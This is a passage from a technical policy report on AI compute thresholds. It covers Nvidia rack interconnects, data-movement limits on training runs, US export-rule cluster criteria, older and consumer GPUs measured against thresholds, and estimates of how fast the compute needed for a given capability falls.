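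### From eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks

NVLink is Nvidia's fast interconnect for chips that work closely together. It connects the eight chips of one server in a standard H100 system, and 72 chips in a Blackwell or Rubin rack. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes those 72 chips as behaving like a single accelerator. The table gives NVLink speeds for both directions combined. Its last column shows the largest model that fits in memory at 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations.

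| System | Chips | High-bandwidth memory | NVLink per chip | NVLink in total | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 0.9 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s | 40 billion parameters |
| GB200 rack (Blackwell) | 72 | 13.8 TB | 1.8 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 860 billion |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 3.0 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 1.3 trillion |

The Blackwell row comes from a comparison by the cloud provider CUDO Compute, which draws on Nvidia's announcements of January 2026 and third-party analysis. Rubin's figures have changed since then. An earlier Nvidia datasheet gives the rack 260 TB/s of NVLink, or 3.6 TB/s per chip, while the current product page gives 216 TB/s for the rack. The difference doesn't affect how large a model fits.

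A trillion-parameter model used to need at least 25 H100 servers, connected by a network that gives each chip about 0.1 TB/s in both directions combined. A single Rubin rack can now hold the model because each chip has 3.6 times as much memory and NVLink connects nine times as many chips. The rack's links are also 30 times as fast as the network between the H100 servers. Traffic from tensor and expert parallelism used to be confined to eight chips or slowed down by the network, but it can now run at full speed across the whole rack.

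A rack that can hold a model may still take too long to train it. A Rubin rack running in 16-bit at 40% utilisation would need about 33 years to train a trillion-parameter dense model on 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3's 10.7 TB fit in the rack, and pre-training it would take about six months at 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek's own run took 54 days on 2,048 chips in 256 servers. The six-month estimate relies on Nvidia's stated speeds and assumes utilisation stays the same. Faster links should raise utilisation, since communication was a major obstacle in DeepSeek's run, but the relatively slower memory could lower it.

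Chip counts also depend on what Nvidia counts as a chip. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* calls the planned Rubin system NVL144, but its performance relative to the GB300 rack matches that of today's 72-chip rack. The 144 comes from counting the two large pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Nvidia also lists eight-chip and four-chip versions, so not every Rubin chip ends up in a 72-chip rack.

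### Where data movement limits the largest runs

Adding chips to a training run eventually stops helping, because each chip gets a smaller piece of work and has to exchange more data relative to it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a model to estimate when this happens. They treat the AI being trained as a stack of large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, and use a program to search for the best combination of the four kinds of parallelism. They require the run to finish in three months and use about 20 tokens per parameter. They also assume that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly among experts, and both assumptions make the results optimistic.

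They place the limit where utilisation drops below 80% of what one chip can sustain alone.

| Chip | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because computing speed rose more than network bandwidth between the two generations. In the model's figures for eight-chip servers, computing speed more than tripled while bandwidth only doubled. A faster chip can therefore reach the data-movement limit sooner, although it still does more work in total.

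Above these limits, a developer can keep adding chips at lower utilisation until the run reaches an absolute barrier at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The barrier comes from latency, the minimum delay before a result is available, which extra chips can't reduce.

1. A matrix multiplication and the communication that follows take at least 9 millionths of a second, however small the piece of work.
2. A model with 100 blocks needs 400 of these in sequence for each batch, so a batch takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second.
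3. Three months allow about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens each, that makes 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model has about 430 trillion parameters, and training it takes 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Larger batches would raise both limits, because more of the work could run in parallel. But beyond a certain size, a larger batch hardly improves each parameter update, and researchers disagree about how fast that size grows with the model. Under an assumption about this growth from earlier DeepSeek research, the H100's limit for dense models rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the assumption rather optimistic. Better hardware raises the limit less. Connecting all the H100s at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and also cutting latency tenfold raises it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

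These limits barely affect clusters near a low threshold. A training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over three months would need about 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilisation, more than 8,000 times the export rule's 758. Each chip in a smaller cluster works on larger matrices and does more computing between exchanges of data. In 2024 training runs, one matrix multiplication on one chip typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times as long as the delays that matter at the largest scale.

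Developers would probably run out of money before they reached the physical limits on training. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars. A regulator can't rely on limits on data movement to keep small clusters from training capable models, unless the links between the chips are much slower than those in an ordinary AI data centre.

### Testing the networking criterion

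The networking figures of 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 executive order and 300 Gbit/s in the 2024 proposal could each apply to one link or to a server's total. The next table gives the per-link and total speeds for three designs, counting traffic in one direction over connections outside the server or rack. The A100 and H100 figures come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia.

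| Design | Per chip (Gbit/s) | Per server or rack (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip A100 server | 200 | 1,600 |
| Eight-chip H100 server | 400 | 3,200 |
| 72-chip Rubin rack | 1,800 | about 130,000 |

All three designs meet the order's criterion on either reading. But if only the speed of a single link counts, and each chip has one link, the proposal would have excluded clusters of standard A100 servers of any size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on clusters of A100s in groups of eight. The exclusion would have made little difference in practice, since reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 321,000 A100s.

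The proposal also doesn't say whether to count a link's bandwidth in one direction or both. Nvidia adds both directions together for Rubin, which doubles the figure. On that basis, the A100's link comes to 400 Gbit/s and passes.

It is unclear whether a rack counts as one machine or several under the Federal Register text, which refers to machines connected by "data center networking". If NVLink inside a rack counts as networking, it is more than fast enough to qualify, but an owner could argue that the whole rack is one machine and that only its external links matter. The distinction doesn't currently affect whether a cluster of Rubin racks qualifies, because the external links are also easily fast enough. It could matter for future designs that keep more of the traffic inside the rack.

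Katten lists data replication among the signs that linked sites operate as one under the 2026 export rule. This is harder to check from a hardware inventory than a bandwidth figure is, but the test doesn't depend on how fast the links are.

### Training across several sites

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tests a way to train one model on separate groups of chips. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard data-parallel training, because each group trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates in the background, without waiting for the others. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for standard training. Results were also comparable for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and groups with different generations of Google's chips could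 work on the same run.

The method was also designed to keep training going when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, it kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for standard training. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a 12-billion-parameter model that was trained across four regions of the United States and matched the quality of training in a single data centre.

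These results come from models much smaller than the largest ones. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's total. Google DeepMind found that the method compares better with standard training as models grow, but that trend would have to continue over a much larger range for the method to work at the frontier. Such progress weakens any cluster criterion based on bandwidth, but it doesn't reduce the FLOP a run needs. Each group must also still hold a complete copy of the model, so the memory floor applies to every group separately.

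## What older and consumer chips add

In Google DeepMind's tests of distributed training, chips of different generations worked on the same run. Thresholds are usually set on the assumption that a developer buys the current generation of data-centre chips. They might miss a cluster built from data-centre chips that their first owners no longer need, such as Nvidia's V100 and A100 and in time the H100, or from consumer graphics cards, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. A low threshold might also catch people who merely own good graphics cards.

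### The hardware compared

Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, and link speeds add both directions together.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB300 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | 2022 | 2025 |
| 16-bit speed | 125 | 312 | 990 | 2,500 | 165 | 210 |
| 8-bit speed | – | – | 1,980 | 5,000 | 330 | 419 |
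| TPP | 2,000 | 4,992 | 15,840 | 60,000 | 5,285 | 6,704 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 80 | 80 | 288 | 24 | 32 |
| Link to other chips (GB/s) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 64 | 128 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,400 | 450 | 575 |
| Purchase price | – | – | $26,000 | $42,000 | $1,599 | $1,999 |
| Rent per hour, November 2026 | – | $1.94 | $3.92 | $9.32 | – | – |
| 16-bit speed per watt (H100 = 1) | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
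| 16-bit speed per purchase dollar (H100 = 1) | – | – | 1 | 1.55 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 16-bit speed per rental dollar (H100 = 1) | – | 0.64 | 1 | 1.06 | – | – |

The RTX 5090's speeds, memory and power come from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, and its launch price comes from The FPS Review. The prices of both consumer cards are launch prices, which probably understate what buyers paid in 2026. The H100 and GB300 prices come from Epoch AI's data for 2025, and the GB300's rent is AIMultiple's posted price for the B300.

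The consumer cards' TPP looks too high for their listed speeds because these cards have two speeds in each of the 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The table lists the slower speed, but TPP is based on the faster one. The RTX 5090, for example, performs 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it adds up products in 16-bit precision, but half that with the more precise 32-bit sums that training normally uses.

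Old chips also lack newer number formats. NVIDIA describes the V100's matrix circuits as working on one 16-bit format, FP16. The A100 added BF16, a 16-bit format whose much wider range of values makes training more stable, and the H100 added 8-bit numbers. A V100 therefore gains nothing from the 8-bit and 4-bit methods that have reduced the number of chips in recent runs.

### How much of the saving survives

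At launch prices, RTX 5090s provide 2.8 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as H100s, but most of that advantage can disappear in a large training run.

At equal utilisation, 4.7 RTX 5090s match the 16-bit speed of one H100. They cost $9,400 and draw 2.7 kilowatts, compared with the H100's 0.7. If slow links cut their utilisation from 41% to 24%, as in the earlier slow-network example, it takes eight cards, which cost $16,000 and draw 4.6 kilowatts. The same speed in GB300s costs about $17,000 and draws less than 0.6 kilowatts, so the eight cards save little over current data-centre hardware even before electricity is counted. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 30% added for cooling, the eight cards use about $5,300 of electricity a year and the H100 about $800.

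Consumer cards compare worse with the H100 at 2026 prices. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, has nearly doubled in price since its launch. If the RTX 5090's price had risen in proportion, the eight cards needed to replace one H100 would cost $30,000, more than the H100 itself. They would also fill a whole server, while an H100 takes up an eighth of one.

The penalty for slow links is the least certain part of this calculation. An RTX 5090 has 14% of the H100's link speed and 21% of its 16-bit speed, so on paper it has about a third less bandwidth for each operation. It also has only 32 GB of memory, so holding DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bytes per parameter takes 336 cards instead of 135 H100s, and splitting the model across more cards adds traffic. Consumer cards have no NVLink, so this traffic shares the server's ordinary connections. A small model on a few cards may lose very little speed,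 but a large one on hundreds of cards could lose more than the example assumes.

Space and failures matter most at the scale of frontier runs. The next table shows what it would take to match the 16-bit speed of the 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. That training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours. The last column assumes that interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips.

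| Chip | Number | Eight-chip servers | Power of chips alone (MW) | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 11 | 2.8 hours |
| A100 | 52,000 | 6,500 | 21 | 53 minutes |
| RTX 5090 | 77,000 | 9,700 | 45 | 35 minutes |
| RTX 4090 | 98,000 | 12,300 | 44 | 28 minutes |
| V100 | 130,000 | 16,200 | 39 | 21 minutes |

Chips near the end of their working lives may fail more often than Meta's new ones did, although they have also outlasted any early manufacturing faults. A standard training job that stops every 20 or 30 minutes would spend much of its time restarting. Methods that let the remaining groups of chips continue after a failure would reduce the lost time.

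The power column is somewhat reassuring for a regulator. A frontier-scale cluster of old or consumer chips needs two to four times as much power as the H100 cluster and many more servers, so it is easier to notice from outside. Small clusters are still hard to notice. Matching the 16-bit speed of 758 H100s would take 3,600 RTX 5090s, which together draw about two megawatts, as much as many industrial sites use for other purposes.

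### What developers have trained on such chips

Older data-centre chips once trained the leading models, so they can clearly handle large training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on V100s. Google researchers led by David Patterson later estimated that the run took 10,000 V100s about 15 days, with each chip sustaining 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, or 20% of its peak. Better software might raise that percentage today. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s. Utilisation on A100s has ranged from 49% for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA to an average of 21% in *EngGPT2*.

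The documented work on consumer cards is far smaller. *Quartet II* used a single RTX 5090 to test its 4-bit method on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. *LLMQ*, which describes software for training on consumer cards, reports that four RTX 4090s in one workstation can train a 32-billion-parameter model at about half their peak speed. The software keeps some data in ordinary memory to make the model fit.

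A machine that can run the training software may still be far too slow to finish a training run. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take four RTX 4090s about six years at half their 8-bit speed. Finishing in 90 days would take 96 cards at the same utilisation. The workstation result doesn't show that 96 cards could reach that utilisation, because they would have to exchange data between 12 or more servers instead of inside one. Measured by TPP, the 96 cards equal 32 H100s, which exceeds the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft agreement but is far below every other threshold in this field.

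### Which chips count

US export rules put advanced chips in a category called 3A090, and the 12 million TPP in the 2026 export rule is a sum over chips in that category and equipment containing them. The text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Besides the chips above the main thresholds, it covers some weaker ones:

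- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A note then excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800.

The V100 falls outside the category. Its TPP of 2,000 is too low for the first of these lines, and because the chip is very large, its performance density is only about 2.5, which is too low for the second. Six thousand V100s have a combined TPP of 12 million, but none of it counts toward the legal total.

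Whether a consumer card counts depends on the 4,800 TPP line. Vast.ai, a rental marketplace, lists the RTX 4080 in *Rent RTX 4080 GPUs* at 389.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of about 3,100, so the card doesn't count. The exclusion depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets the card, so it would still apply if a data centre held 4,000 RTX 4080s, with a combined TPP of about 12.5 million. The RTX 4090 and 5090 are above the line, so they count.

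| Chip | Counts under 3A090 | Chips to exceed 12 million aggregate TPP | Chips to reach 16 H100-equivalents, by TPP | By 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | No | No number is enough | 127 | 127 |
| A100 | Yes | 2,404 | 51 | 51 |
| H100 | Yes | 758 | 16 | 16 |
| RTX 4080 | No | No number is enough | 82 | 163 |
| RTX 4090 | Yes | 2,271 | 48 | 96 |
| RTX 5090 | Yes | 1,790 | 38 | 76 |

This treatment of consumer cards dates from 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) revised its first chip controls. The 2022 version covered only chips with fast links to other chips, which left out graphics cards. The revision removed that condition and created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for which the more powerful consumer cards are eligible. Suppliers to a data centre above the 2026 threshold cannot use the exception, because that control allows no licence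 exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, according to National Law Review.

A chip's age makes no difference under the 2026 rule. A second-hand A100 has the same TPP as a new one, and the rule can cover chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago. Data centres that were already providing the restricted access when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence.

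Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS now reviews applications to export certain older chips from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and must have been on sale in the United States in January 2026. Every chip in the first table except the GB300 meets the TPP and bandwidth limits. An independent US laboratory must also test each shipment, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the US market has received.

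The general reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have counted any machines with fast enough networking, including V100s, whether or not their chips fell in the 3A090 category. But a cluster would need 800,000 V100s to reach the rule's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second.

### How long old chips stay in service

Prices in 2026 suggest that data centre upgrades haven't yet produced the large supply of cheap old chips that a rule-maker might expect. The V100 is almost ten years old, but *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that it can still run some medium-sized language models, and that versions with 32 GB have begun to sell at a premium of about $200. Rents for the A100 and H100 also rose this year, and the rent for the RTX PRO 6000 rose by 73%.

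Owners keep old chips because they can rent them out for more than they cost to run. An A100 with its share of the server draws about 0.8 kilowatts. Again assuming that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and cooling adds 30% to the power used, running it takes about 10 cents of electricity an hour, while the median rent AIMultiple reports is $1.94 an hour. Even after paying for staff, space and repairs, an owner with spare power has little reason to switch the chip off.

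An owner who is short of power may decide differently. At the same posted rents, each kilowatt of power supply earns $2.40 an hour with A100s, $3.10 with H100s and $4.90 with B300s. Replacing A100s with B300s roughly doubles the income from the same grid connection and frees the old chips for someone with cheaper or more plentiful power. That could put more used chips on the market even while demand for computing is strong. But new chips are expensive and have been hard to get, which slows replacement.

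A large stock of used chips could eventually come onto the market. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $88 billion on AI chips between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, mostly on H100s. At about $30,000 each, that would have bought well over a million H100s. One percent of a million would supply 13 clusters of 758 chips. The H100 is also much more useful secondhand than the V100, because it handles 8-bit numbers and has more than twice the memory.

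Current demand is weak evidence about when older chips will become nearly free. B300 rents fell in November after the new export rules left some Asian capacity without customers, and a longer fall could push A100 rents down towards running costs. Inspectors would then have to find chips whose second owners don't appear in any manufacturer's sales records. For now, 2026 prices contradict the assumption behind any rule that is based on an expected flood of nearly free hardware.

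### When a low threshold starts to catch ordinary owners

MIRI set its cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly to avoid affecting hobbyists. The notes to its draft, published by If Anyone Builds It, point out that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, 16 of which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and that a few old gaming consoles wouldn't reach the threshold by accident. The notes also give the technical reason that 16 H100s, at 50% utilisation in 8-bit numbers, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the draft's lower training threshold, but two years to perform 10²⁴, above which the draft prohibits training.

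The threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents is 253,440 TPP. An RTX 5090 has 6,704 TPP, so 38 cards reach the threshold. At the launch price they cost $76,000, less than a sixth of MIRI's figure for the H100s. A gamer owns far fewer cards, but a visual-effects studio or a university laboratory could have 38 on one network.

The number of RTX 5090s needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on how the rule measures speed. It is 76 if the rule counts 16-bit speed with precise sums, but only 19 if it counts the fastest format each chip supports, because the RTX 5090 has 4-bit circuits and the H100 doesn't. Training time also depends on the format. At the 50% utilisation in MIRI's example, 38 cards would take about two weeks to perform 10²² FLOP in 8-bit numbers with precise sums, twice as long as the H100s. They would take less than four days in 4-bit numbers, although a 4-bit operation may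 contribute less to training.

Advertised speeds can produce a much larger error. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", which is the 4-bit speed with sparsity. An official who mistook this for an ordinary 8-bit speed would calculate a TPP of 26,816, four times the correct value, and conclude that ten cards are enough. HP lists the A800, a version of the A100, at 1,247, which is twice the A100's 8-bit integer speed without sparsity.

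How quickly the number of cards needed falls depends on how fast consumer cards improve. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compares the RTX 5090 with the 4090 in the same 8-bit format and finds a gain of 27%. The cards launched about 27 months apart, which works out to 11% a year. The table also uses two faster rates based on past gains in price-performance. These assume that a card at a constant price improves as quickly as other graphics processors did from 2006 to 2021 (33% a year) or as AI chips did from 2023 to 2025 (49% a year). All three projections start from the RTX 5090's launch in January 2025 and count cards by TPP.

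| Improvement per year | Top consumer cards to reach the threshold now | January 2030 | January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 38 | 23 | 14 |
| 33% | 38 | 10 | 3 |
| 49% | 38 | 6 | 1 |

At 11%, the threshold in 2035 would cover small studios and laboratories but hardly any households. At 33%, it would cover an enthusiast with three graphics cards in one computer, and at 49% it would cover anyone who bought that year's best card.

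The lowest rate has the most direct evidence, though it rests on a single change of generation. The RTX 5090 also cost 25% more at launch than the 4090, so speed per dollar hardly changed. The 49% rate comes from data-centre chips, where much of the improvement in TPP came from extra 4-bit circuits. The RTX 5090 has 4-bit circuits too, but they run only twice as fast as its 8-bit ones, so they add nothing to its TPP. Gaming cards therefore may not follow the trend for AI chips, but the longer record makes 33% hard to dismiss over ten years.

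According to MIRI's notes, the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. That would halve the starting number of cards to 19, and at 11% a year the number would be 12 in 2030 and 7 in 2035.

The threshold applies to connected chips, so 38 cards in 38 separate homes don't form a cluster. But a rule with no minimum link speed might count 38 gaming computers on an internet café's local network as a cluster.

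The draft's provision on chip sales could affect ordinary buyers sooner. It asks governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, to stop people from assembling clusters out of loose chips. A single RTX 5090 is 0.42 of an H100 by TPP. If the TPP of the best consumer card grows 11% a year, it would pass one H100-equivalent in 2033, and at 33% a year it would do so in early 2028. Governments would then be expected to monitor the sale of even a single top gaming card.

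## How the compute needed for a given capability falls

Of the three kinds of progress, only better algorithmic efficiency can bring a fixed-capability run below a threshold in operations per second.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the low rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the high rate it would take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about ten days. According to the paper, a dangerous model could eventually take less compute than the legal threshold for training runs, so regulators would have to lower the threshold. Dangerous runs would also begin to fit on small clusters that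 nobody monitors.

### How researchers measure it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* measures a model's efficiency by how little compute it needs, in training or in use, to match another model's results. Only training compute matters for sizing a cluster. Efficiency gains can come from better training data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the estimates, suggests that data may account for most of them.

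The simplest method is to fix a test score and find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date. If that minimum falls from F₁ to F₂ over *t* years, it falls by a factor of (F₁ ÷ F₂)^(1/*t*) a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a 40-fold reduction a year.

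Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the estimated fall in compute depends on the score chosen. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better methods appear to add little. They might need enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard score, so better methods appear to account for nearly all of the improvement.

The other method fits a scaling law to models of different dates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from this one:

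**L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially over time, then looked for the growth rates that best fit the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to three.

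This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Compute and methods also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. With updated data, Epoch AI gives the interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

### The competing estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then assumed that

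**capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b**

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. Models in one family share a training recipe but differ in size, so comparing them gives k. Twelve Llama models from three families gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The uncertainty comes mostly from k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

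MIRI used the same-score method on models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given score fell between 2-fold and almost 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The median was 16-fold and a weighted average was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the post's title. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

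In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. Those parts' midpoints are about 20 months apart, which implies a reduction of roughly 3.5-fold a year. But their regression puts the whole gain before mid-2024, so this rate is a rough average and not a steady trend.

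When Mertens and colleagues instead looked for the smallest training run that reached a fixed, modest score, the compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The same dataset therefore supports both a slow rate of decline and a very fast one.

| Estimate | Data | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
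| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models, rate from the most capable | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Survey, including post-training | 10-fold | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Lowest-compute models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold | 2–200 (author's own view) |

### Catching up is faster than leading

The low estimates mostly describe progress across the industry or among its leaders, while MIRI measures how quickly others catch up. A developer that is catching up knows that the capability is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the outputs of existing models. The leader has none of these advantages. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences among the leading models to training compute.

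Part of the measured catch-up is an artefact, because the first model to reach a score may have used far more compute than necessary. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Training methods did not become several times more efficient in that week.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. The author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the estimate was too high, since newer models may have trained specifically for the benchmarks and many use more compute per answer. For the next year, the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold on the same measure, close to the author's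 20-fold.

A developer training a model to a fixed capability is catching up with earlier developers, so a 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed is probably too low an estimate for testing a cluster threshold. The 3-fold estimate comes from pre-training alone and misses much of what later developers can use. But the 57-fold average depends heavily on one extreme score level. About 10-fold a year is a reasonable central figure, with 3-fold as a slow case, though the evidence for any single number is weak.

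### Some gains appear only in large runs

Many of the measured gains may not be available to a developer with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, which replaced it and is used in today's chatbots. To reach a higher level, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Most other improvements they tested were small and saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

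Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, they estimate that all improvements since 2012 reduced the compute needed 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that reduction on a log scale. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total reduction could be as little as 20-fold.

Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the runs they are meant to describe, so their results have to be extrapolated a long way. The experiments also didn't test better data or post-training. Models have continued to improve over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

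Still, the finding is a good reason not to project historical rates forward automatically. A developer reproducing a transformer from 2024 can't save compute by switching to transformers again. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold, so the rate of progress by that second measure is zero.

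Progress might continue even if governments limited the size of clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute. With less compute, they might look for methods that work at smaller scales.

### GPT-2: how much was hardware and how much software

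The cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has fallen about 600-fold, according to figures Willison (2026) quotes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has repeatedly reproduced the model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour. In January 2026, Karpathy beat its score on CORE, an average of 22 tests, with a model trained on eight H100s in about three hours.

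Two earlier reproductions, described in Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* and Willison's *nanochat* (2025), help to separate the causes.

| Run | Machine | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | 8 H100s | about 12 | $24 | about $290 |
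| Karpathy, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |

Training time fell from 24 hours to 3.04 across Karpathy's runs, which all used the same type of machine, so faster chips explain none of the fall. Better software made training 7.9 times as fast in about 18 months, or roughly a 4-fold speedup per year. The speedup only approximates the fall in FLOP, because the 2024 run used a different test and some of the time saved may come from higher utilisation. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports a later record of 1.65 hours.

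Each of the 32 TPU v3 chips in the 2019 machine has a peak of about 123 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they could perform at most 2.4 × 10²¹ operations in 168 hours. Eight H100s could perform at most 8.7 × 10¹⁹ in 3.04 hours. If utilisation was the same, software reduced the operations needed 27-fold, and cheaper computing explains the remaining factor of 21 in the 600-fold fall in cost.

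However, Google charged $8 an hour for a board of four TPU v3 chips, so OpenAI may have used 128 chips instead of 32. Software would then account for a factor of about 110 and hardware for a factor of only 5.

On either assumption, software improved 1.6-fold to 2-fold a year over the seven years, less than the usual estimate of 3-fold. The slower rate fits the finding that small runs gain less from new methods. It could also mean that few people tried to train such a small model efficiently until recently, which would explain the faster progress since 2024.

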